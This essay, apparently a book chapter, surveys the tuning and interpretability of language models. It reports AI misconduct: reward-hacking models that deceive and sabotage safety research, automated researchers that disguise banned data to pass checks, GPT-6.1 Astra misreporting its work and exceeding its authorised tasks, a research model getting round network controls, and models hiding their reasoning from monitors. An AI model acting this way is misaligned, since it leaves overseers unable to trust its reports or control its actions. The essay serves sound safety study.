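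The constitution affects the weights through training data. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses it to generate synthetic examples and to rank answers. The document contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons, but relies mostly on explaining reasons. Anthropic thinks explaining reasons makes training more likely to produce good values, and admits that Claude's outputs may not always match the text.

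OpenAI's equivalent, the *Model Spec* (2025), sets out the intended behaviour of the models behind its products, including how they should handle conflicting instructions. An update in late 2026 organised it around five values, the first of which is to be faithful to human intent. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts the spec's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and thinks the update widened the gap. The two companies' models may differ much less than these documents do.

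Software companies have long written specifications of this sort for programmers to implement in code. With a language model, training takes the place of writing the code. The Model Spec can state that a model should admit uncertainty, but it doesn't determine which weights will make the model do so, so OpenAI has to test whether its models comply. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests for this purpose and calls the Spec a "north star" towards which the company keeps adjusting its systems. Thompson similarly specified two tones and two voltages for his circuit and left the wiring to the search.

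### Whether tuning creates abilities or selects them

The formula for reinforcement learning suggests that tuning selects from what a model could already do. If training found the exact maximum of the reward minus the penalty, the new probability of each answer would be proportional to:

π₀(*y* | *x*) × *e*^(*r*/β)

Suppose a model originally gives a curt answer 90 per cent of the time and a helpful one 10 per cent of the time, and the reward model scores the curt answer 0 and the helpful one 2. The helpful answer's share rises to 45 per cent with β at 1, and to 86 per cent with β at 0.5. An answer that started with zero probability would stay at zero, but a language model gives every possible text at least a minute probability. Raising an answer from one in a trillion to one in two would therefore count as selection in this formula, although anybody who used the model would see it as creation.

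Experiments with small datasets also point towards selection. In *LIMA* (2023), Chunting Zhou and colleagues tuned a model with 65 billion weights on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples. People judged its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43 per cent of comparisons. The researchers concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that tuning mainly teaches it which style to use. InstructGPT fits this view because it sometimes followed instructions in other languages, even though more than 96 per cent of its tuning data was in English.

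If tuning mostly selects among abilities a model already has, unwanted abilities may survive it. In 2024, Andrew Lee and colleagues tuned a version of GPT-2 to stop producing toxic language, then compared the weights before and after. The parts that promoted toxic words had barely changed. Small changes elsewhere kept those parts from becoming active, and the researchers could bring the toxic language back by adjusting a few weights. The same year, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that removing a single direction from the internal activity of each of 13 chat models stopped it from refusing harmful requests, so the models had kept the ability to help with requests they had learned to refuse.

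Reasoning is a harder case. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without example answers. The rewards depended on whether the final answer was correct and in the right format. On problems from a difficult American mathematics competition, the model's first-attempt success rate rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. Without being shown how, it also began to write longer solutions and go back over its own steps.

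Yang Yue and colleagues argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) that reinforcement learning adds less than it seems to. They let models try each problem many times and found that the original models could already produce the reasoning paths that the tuned models used. As training went on, the range of problems a model could solve often shrank.

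An invented example shows how tuning can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose that a pretrained model solves problem A in 10 per cent of its attempts and problem B in 1 per cent, and that after tuning it solves A in 80 per cent and never solves B. With one attempt per problem, its average rises from 5.5 to 40 per cent. With 500 attempts per problem, the tuned model will solve only A, while the original model will almost certainly solve both, since its chance of missing B every time is 0.99^500, or less than 1 per cent.

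Other researchers have reported exceptions. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia found in 2025 that after much longer training, a model solved some problems that its original version failed on every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training with a curriculum can also extend a model's abilities beyond those it started with. The order of problems could plausibly matter because a model that always fails at a problem gets no reward and so, by the formula in Turner's argument, learns nothing from it. Training on easier problems may make some useful step more common, so that the model occasionally succeeds at the harder one.

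Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, in which a model learns from the answers of a stronger one, can add new patterns of reasoning, so tuning can do more than select among the patterns a model already has. Their results apply to the six training methods they compared. Selection can still matter a great deal in practice, because most users ask a question once, not 500 times.

### An update that flattered its users

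In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users used at the time. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days.

OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Results from the standard tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and it released the model.

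OpenAI could identify a likely cause by looking at the rewards and undo the damage by restoring the old model, without understanding the circuits involved. But it had not predicted the damage, because each change had seemed beneficial on its own.

### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Jan Betley and colleagues had reported a stranger side effect that February. They tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. When they asked the model about other things, it sometimes said that AI should enslave people, or gave dangerous advice to a bored user. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were of this kind, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The name fits Chalmers's definition, though it has nothing to do with model size, because the researchers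 had trained the model only to write insecure code.

Tuning on any code might have disturbed the model, so the controls matter. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), models tuned on secure code did not misbehave, and neither did models tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the secure set's prompts overlap with those of the insecure set by less than 5 per cent, so the two sets differ in more than security. The educational control is better evidence than the secure-code one because it contains the same flawed code and changes only the reason for requesting it.

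Later studies make it unlikely that the original result was a fluke. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on four model families from two companies, collecting 30 answers to each of the eight questions, and alignment fell in all four families. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* used 13 datasets that produce the effect, and for 12 of them it used good answers to the same prompts as a control.

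*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) extended the experiment from code to bad advice. The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and tuned GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Wrong answers in every subject produced broad misbehaviour, and correct ones did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model tuned on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones, though they are harder for developers to catch by reading the data.

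The researchers got the same effect from reinforcement learning, where a model receives only a score and never sees a bad answer written by someone else. They took this as a sign that training was drawing on something the model already contained.

### Personas learned from text

Their explanation begins with pretraining. To predict text by many kinds of people and characters, a model has to represent what they are like. If developers then tune it on bad medical advice, it could learn to be wrong only about medicine, or it could become more like a character who gives bad advice in general. Either change reduces the loss on the training examples, but the second also makes the model give bad advice on other subjects, such as recommending bank robbery.

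This explains the educational control, since a helpful teacher might write insecure code for a class. It also fits work by Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues, who found that they could train a model to give bad advice in only one subject if they added a penalty for changing its behaviour in others. Without the penalty, the model learned to give bad advice more broadly, which reduced the loss more efficiently.

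Wang and colleagues looked for the characters inside GPT-4o by using a sparse autoencoder to compare its features before and after tuning. They found ten features that strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The one with the strongest effect was most active on speech by morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Reasoning models that had been rewarded for bad answers sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

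The feature also gave an early warning. It became noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the tuning data was bad and the model still scored zero on the researchers' test of misbehaviour. But the researchers already knew what misbehaviour they were looking for, and had questions that reliably provoked it. They also found that different datasets led to different kinds of misbehaviour, and no single feature matched them all. The feature gave them a good way to control the misbehaviour and explained part of it, but they said a fuller explanation might require analysing circuits.

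In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four openly published models. By strengthening single features, they made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They also searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text associated with these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the idea that the characters come from human writing, though the search can't show that a model trained without such stories would be immune.

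Anthropic's researchers have given a similar account. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues asked a model to act out a trait, such as malice or sycophancy, and then to avoid it. They subtracted the model's average internal activity when avoiding the trait from its average when acting it out, and called the resulting direction a persona vector. When later tuning moved a model along a trait's vector, it tended to show more of that trait.

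Anthropic also studied whether the problem could arise without deliberately bad data. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on some of Anthropic's own tasks that allowed this. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to deceive and to sabotage AI safety research. Ordinary safety tuning afterwards improved its behaviour in conversations but left it misaligned in some longer tasks.

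The most effective remedy was to say in the training prompts that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated but misbehaved much less elsewhere. On the persona account, cheating makes a model more like a cheat only when it goes against instructions, because a model that cheats with permission is just following them. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) confirms the main pattern. Misalignment rose when models began to exploit their rewards, but not in runs where they never learned to. Models trained with permission scored much like the runs without exploitation.

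The same study tried to give a model this permission in advance, by training it on synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model came to assert this belief, even under hostile questioning, but the belief did not stop it from generalising badly from later rewards. This suggests that a model trained on written statements of values may learn to endorse them without their governing how it generalises from later training.

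Tuning can reverse the insecure-code effect quickly. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated it with about 120 examples of secure code, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. But the model tuned on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one tuned on secure code. They suggested that tuning on another subject mainly suppresses the wider misbehaviour without undoing what the model learned. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can hide the misbehaviour until some feature of the context triggers it. A developer who tests only ordinary conversations could then wrongly conclude that the problem is solved.

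### Ten failures reduced and a release cancelled

In 2026, developers had strong evidence that tuning works. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used copies of Claude Opus 4.8 to invent and test ways of tuning smaller models to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and made-up claims. Five copies worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours, and each method they tried could use about half an hour of training on one processor.

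The researchers measured what share of the possible improvement a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 would count as 0.5, for example. For each failure, they took the geometric mean of the results of three to five tests, so a method that achieved nothing on one test scored zero overall. The best methods reduced all ten failures, both on these tests and on another that the automated researchers never saw, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In two runs on sycophancy, however, the full system achieved only 23 and 29 per cent of the possible improvement.

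The automated methods also beat proposals from 28 experienced human researchers on the seven failures they worked on. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the best automated method came from roughly 150 attempts.

Nearly three quarters of the methods trained a model partly on its own outputs, and the rules forbade copying answers from a stronger model. So the small models could often already produce the better behaviour, which again looks like selection. Some methods, however, drew on knowledge of mechanisms. For example, methods against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) combined tuning with changes to the refusal direction that Arditi's team had found.

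In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5's best set, of around 2,400 examples, brought the early version's alignment score to 65 per cent. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72 per cent. The trial covered only the ten chosen failures, and the early version had already learned from some alignment data. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

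The automated researchers also needed supervision. Chen and colleagues caught them cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a higher score by chance, but a few agents tried to disguise banned training data to get it past the program that checked their plans.

OpenAI had more difficulty with its largest models. It had described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorised scope. It credited changes ranging from the pretraining data to how answers were graded during reinforcement learning. But the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The two findings do not strictly contradict each other, because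 a more capable model may simply complete more of the attacks it begins.

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but cancelled the release in September after internal tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking first.

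The update also made GPT-6.1 Astra less likely than earlier models to give up when a task became difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between safety and other aims, and Mint reports that the company had to choose between a more persistent model and one that avoided unauthorised actions. Training that rewards a model for finishing hard tasks may strengthen a tendency to keep going, even beyond what the user has allowed. OpenAI has not published evidence that this happened.

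OpenAI planned to fix GPT-6.1 Astra by putting the same underlying model through further reinforcement learning, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to OpenAI's own assessment, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning.

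Anthropic's results and OpenAI's are compatible. Tuning can reduce a failure that people have described and can measure, even if nobody knows how the weights produce it. Developers can repeat the tuning until the test scores are acceptable, and can withhold a model whose scores are not. But rewarding one quality may damage another, as it did with GPT-4o, and developers will notice only if they test for the damage. The scores also become less informative if models learn to recognise the tests. Without an explanation of the mechanism, developers then cannot use the scores to answer METR's question of whether a model has become honest or has learned to avoid detection.

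### Controls outside the model

OpenAI supplements tuning with measures that do not require anyone to know why a model does what it does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists alignment alongside isolated computing environments, safeguards that block certain actions, and monitoring. By then, OpenAI had also begun to let outside assessors, including METR, evaluate its models and monitoring, as its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes.

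On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training got round the network controls meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but that the run continued for roughly two and a half hours more. OpenAI then halted training of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese news site IT之家. The company has since built a control room that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but operators still have to know when to give that order.

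## From 2024: How much of a large model can be explained

If operators could read a model's internal activity as it ran, they would know sooner when to stop it. By the end of 2023, researchers had explained how a very small network added two numbers and used a sparse autoencoder to split the activity of a one-layer language model into readable features. Nobody knew whether such methods would work on a model in public use.

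### Features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They recorded the model's activity about halfway through the network, in the residual stream, which is a running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. They trained three autoencoders of different sizes on this activity. Many features in the larger two were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

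| Features in the autoencoder | Share that were dead | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | About 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | About 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | About 11.7 million |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. Together they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the model's activity, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained.

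The features included one for the Golden Gate Bridge, one for the brain sciences and one for transport infrastructure, which responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages. The bridge feature also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoders only on text.

To check what a feature stood for, the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 passages on which the feature was active. Nearly all of the bridge feature's strongest responses were to mentions of the bridge, while its weaker ones included other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers found it harder to measure how reliably mentions of the bridge activated the feature.

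The researchers also tested whether the feature affected what the model wrote. When asked about its physical form, Claude normally said that it had none. When they held the bridge feature at ten times its usual maximum, Claude said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This is good evidence that the feature caused the change, like the evidence Thompson got by holding the cells of his circuit at fixed values. But no ordinary text drives the feature that high, so the experiment shows more clearly what the feature can do than what it usually does.

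The autoencoders also missed many features. Claude could name every London borough, but even the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60 per cent of them. Anthropic estimated that finding all the features with this method would take far more computation than it took to train the model. The researchers also found features for deception and for seeking power, but warned against reading too much into them, because a model may have a feature for lying and still not lie.

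### A rhyme and a sum

Features alone do not show how a model gets from a question to an answer. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published a method for following the steps, called circuit tracing, and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku:

1. They trained a substitute for the model's layers of neurons. It had 30 million features and imitated what those layers computed.
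2. They ran a prompt through the model and recorded which of these features were active. They kept the model's own pattern of attention and added correction terms wherever the substitute's output was wrong.
3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. With the attention fixed, a contribution is just the feature's activity times the strength of its connection.
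4. They dropped the weak connections, grouped similar features and drew the rest as a graph.
5. They changed some of these features in the original model and checked whether its answer changed as the graph implied.

In one case, the researchers had the model complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to write the line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added "green", it wrote a different line that led naturally to "green" and did not rhyme.

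The researchers repeated the last test on 25 poems, and in 70 per cent of cases the line ended with the word they had added. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because the method missed some plans. Pretraining had rewarded the model only for predicting the next token. But a poet's choice of rhyme affects the words that lead up to it, so a model that anticipates the rhyme can predict those words better.

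Their other case was 36 + 59. One group of features estimated the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60. Another group handled only the last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5, so if the estimate allows anything from 88 to 97, the answer must be 95. The same last-digit features were active in different contexts, such as working out the year of a journal from its volume number.

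When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said that it had used the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The researchers found no sign of this method in its calculation. Claude had presumably learned to describe the method by reading people's explanations, whereas it had learned to add by predicting the answers to sums. MYCIN, by contrast, could show a doctor the rules it had used.

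Lindsey and colleagues reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published were successes. Without the correction terms, the substitute chose the same next token as the real model only about half the time. The graphs also treat the attention pattern as fixed, so they cannot show why the model attended to one earlier word instead of another, which is sometimes the most interesting step. Even for prompts of a few dozen words, a person needed several hours to understand a graph.

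### When simpler methods won

In the same month, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, published disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. The team compared autoencoder features with a much simpler tool, a linear probe, for detecting harmful requests, including jailbreaks unlike any in the training examples.

A probe gives each number in the model's activity a weight and adds up the results. One way to choose the weights is to subtract the average activity on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Suppose that a layer has three neurons, whose averages are (0.8, 0.3, 0.4) on harmful requests and (0.2, 0.3, 0.1) on harmless ones. The weights are then 0.6, 0 and 0.3. A new request with activity (0.7, 0.9, 0.3) scores:

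0.6 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51

The average harmful request scores 0.60 and the average harmless one 0.15, so the probe would classify this one as harmful.

DeepMind's probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar jailbreaks. Classifiers that used a few autoencoder features did worse, and the gap was clearest on the unfamiliar examples, where understanding the model should have helped most. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

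Another result cast doubt on how researchers had been judging autoencoders. A group trained them on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. By the usual measures, including how well a short description predicts when a feature is active, the results looked much like those from trained models. One possible reason is that the text itself has structure. If the word "cheese" always enters a network as the same list of numbers, even random layers will turn it into a recognisable pattern, and an autoencoder can find a feature for cheese. Some features of trained models clearly come from learning, but researchers cannot tell how many from these average scores.

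The Stanford researchers Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues used a benchmark called AxBench to compare ways of making a model write about a chosen concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, though it requires no knowledge of the network's internals. Autoencoders also did worse than averages like those in the example above at detecting a concept. Other researchers have since replied that autoencoders can beat simple baselines.

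According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, different teams who mapped the same model got different results, and features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection to God. Some disagreement is expected, because training an autoencoder has no single best answer. An autoencoder can represent dogs with one feature or with separate features for large and small dogs. The penalty on activity is the same in both cases if only one of the separate features is active at a time, and as strongly as the single feature would be.

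Autoencoders are still useful. A probe can find only what its makers have examples of. An autoencoder doesn't need such examples, and Wang and colleagues used one to discover the "toxic persona" feature. They also tested the feature's effects, and features from a random network would not have passed those tests.

### Probes, audits and networks built to be read

After these setbacks, many researchers began to judge methods by whether they helped with a specific task. Nanda's team argued for this approach in late 2025. It stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and turned to problems where it could measure success.

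Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had already run a test of this kind. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward models that judge its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, using autoencoder features, searches of the training data and conversations with the model. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. The result shows that outsiders can find a hidden aim when developers give them more than chat access. It does not show that the successful teams needed interpretability, because they had several kinds of access at once.

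Anthropic described using a linear probe in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report published with the new model. According to Astral Codex Ten, the company noticed the model behaving suspiciously well in tests that made cheating tempting. Its researchers built a probe for the idea of being in a test, which detected the idea between 8 and 17 per cent of the time. They also suppressed the idea to see whether the model behaved differently. This partly answers METR's question about honesty and detection.

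But a probe is limited by the examples used to make it, and Astral Codex Ten points out that a model may represent the same concept in several ways. Developers also cannot safely use a probe as a training target. If they penalise a model whenever the probe detects dishonesty, while dishonesty still earns reward on its tasks, training may change how the model represents dishonesty so that the probe misses it and the model appears honest.

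OpenAI has tried to make the network itself easier to read by training small models whose weights are mostly zero. On simple tasks, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. However, OpenAI estimated that these models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, so nobody is likely to build a commercial model this way soon.

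A 2026 Anthropic paper looked for a "global workspace" in its models. The term comes from psychology, where it refers to information that many separate processes in the brain can use at once. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, summarises the main finding, which is that the middle layers contain a set of directions that steer the model's output. To find them, researchers nudge the residual stream at one layer and record how the final layer changes. Averaged over many prompts, the effect is roughly:

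change in the final layer = *J* × nudge

Here *J* is a table of numbers that describes the layer's typical influence. Combining *J* with the weights that turn the final layer's output into words gives each common token its own direction in the middle of the network. Activity along the direction for "rabbit" tends to make the model more likely to write "rabbit" later, so researchers can get some idea of what the model is likely to write before it writes it. The original paper studied only one family of closed models. Elie repeated and extended the measurements on open models, but he left most of the work to an AI system and says he is not an expert in the field.

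### What a model writes while it reasons

People can also read the text that a reasoning model produces before it answers, which requires no special tools. For long problems, this text is part of the calculation, because the model uses earlier steps to work out later ones. Such text provided the evidence that an agent knew the attack on Hugging Face was out of scope. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor reading a model's reasoning caught much more cheating than one seeing only its actions.

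A model's written reasoning can still leave out what influenced its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to exam questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39 per cent.

Lindsey and colleagues found one such omission using circuit tracing. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for five times the cosine of a large number, which it could not calculate, and told it that they had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, as if it had calculated it, and multiplied by five to get 4. The graph showed that it had got 0.8 by working backwards from the suggested answer, which a reader could not have told from the written steps.

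Training can make this worse. When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, it often kept cheating but stopped writing about it. OpenAI therefore avoids such penalties, but the problem has grown anyway. In September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that AI agents might now be able to hide their visible reasoning, according to Știrile ProTV's *Cea mai nouă teorie despre „neuronii” IA influențează temerile că ar putea*. GPT-6.2 Astra's skill at evading monitors fits his warning, and developers now have more reason to want evidence from inside the network.

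### The cat-and-car neuron again

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that most neurons have one main job and that researchers can study them directly, without first training an autoencoder. Cammarata had helped persuade the field that neurons were hard to read, and he now says he was wrong. He had helped write *Zoom In*, which described the neuron that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and had started the OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to explain neurons.

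He begins with that neuron, for which he and his co-authors had found no single meaning in 2020. According to a passage quoted by thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, he opened the same grid of images years later and spent a few seconds asking what one thing they might all show. He decided it was a V shape. This explanation can be tested on other images. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activity in the opposite direction. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

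*Zoom In* had also described a circuit in which a neuron for cars seemed to spread its information over several neurons for dogs. If the network was storing "car" in that mixture, some later neuron should recover it. Cammarata found no such neuron, and as far as he knows, nobody has published another circuit of this kind.

His strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1, the image network in which the team had found these examples. Originally, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. Cammarata kept the size and training data the same but added some ordinary architectural improvements introduced since, and 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret.

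He then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. If networks mix unrelated things when they run out of neurons, the small versions should have had the most mixed neurons. Instead, their neurons represented broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for cars, while a larger one might have several for different kinds of car. This is a fair test of the two explanations, although Cammarata himself judged which neurons were easy to interpret.

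He thinks most of the remaining mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's existing uses lead to related ones during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron might think these uses were unrelated, so Saphra's advice to study a network's history would have helped here. In another model, he found a neuron that responded to "pr", to some Bengali and to strings of apparently random characters in web addresses. When he decoded the addresses, he found that they contained words with "pr".

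### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Cammarata also audited a large language model, Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activity in this model can be positive or negative, and he counted these two poles separately. He estimated that about 90 per cent of the poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, that about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and that 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights.

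Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and warns against taking the numbers too seriously. They depend partly on how much weak activity one counts. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The numbers also depend on what counts as one job, such as whether similar idioms in two languages are the same thing. Software errors made some neurons appear to have a second job. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to respond to unrelated text when it was predicting the word "boat", which the software missed because it looked only at earlier words. He would have preferred to give no overall score, but early readers wanted a rough number.

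Much of the excitement came from comparing 90 per cent with the 1.7 per cent of neurons that OpenAI had managed to interpret in 2023 by its most generous measure. As thezvi points out, the two figures are not directly comparable, because they come from different models and different criteria. Hindustan Times reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL, the model OpenAI studied in 2023, and found that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The sampling error for a sample that size is usually no more than about four percentage points. The change of criterion matters much more, because in 2023 an explanation had to predict a neuron's activity on new text, which is harder than finding a theme in the text that activates it.

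Nanda raised this kind of objection. IBTimes UK reports that he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought Cammarata's definition of a single meaning was too loose, and that several of the essay's examples still looked like mixtures. Investigators who can choose any category can often find one that fits an odd collection of things. For example, "pointed things" covers both foxes and pool tables, but few people who had seen only the foxes would have predicted the pool tables.

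Readable neurons would not rule out superposition, either. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, in which a neuron responds to more than one feature. For example, a network with two neurons and two features could store the features as the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons would then respond to both features without superposition, since the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

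Conversely, neurons' outputs can overlap even if every neuron has a single job. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons in 64 layers, and all of them add their outputs to a residual stream of 5,120 numbers. That is too few numbers to give each neuron a separate direction, so the outputs must overlap. Templeton and colleagues applied their autoencoders to the residual stream, so their reason for using them remains even if Cammarata is right about neurons.

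### Attempts to check the claim

On 10 November, Goodfire published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so their results do not confirm the audit's percentages. But they addressed the complaint about loose categories by having AI agents write a description of each neuron and testing what someone could do with that description.

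Given only a neuron's description, a second model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. It only had to distinguish activating passages from random text, which is easy because a judge who knows that a neuron concerns Colorado can rule out most random passages at once. A harder test was to switch a neuron off and replace its strong activity with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. The descriptions could also be used to write new passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

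Tigges and colleagues also found that most of a neuron's activity has little effect on the model's loss, which rose by only 2.9 per cent when they removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations. Most neurons had only one role, or one role that was much more important than the rest. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic and do not claim that a description covers everything a neuron does.

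In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) tested whether the result about weak activity holds in general by measuring how many neurons 23 open models need on each token if their loss may rise by 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model still needed about 20 times as many neurons as the smallest, because it has so many more in total. Cammarata expects larger models to be easier to read because their neurons are more specialised. Each neuron may be easier to read, but following a whole calculation will involve more of them.

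Others had reached similar conclusions about neurons by different routes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and had used neurons to trace circuits. Some of the same people had built AxBench. One suggested explanation is that modern language models have gated layers, in which one set of weights controls how much of each neuron's signal passes through, and that these layers already behave somewhat like sparse autoencoders.

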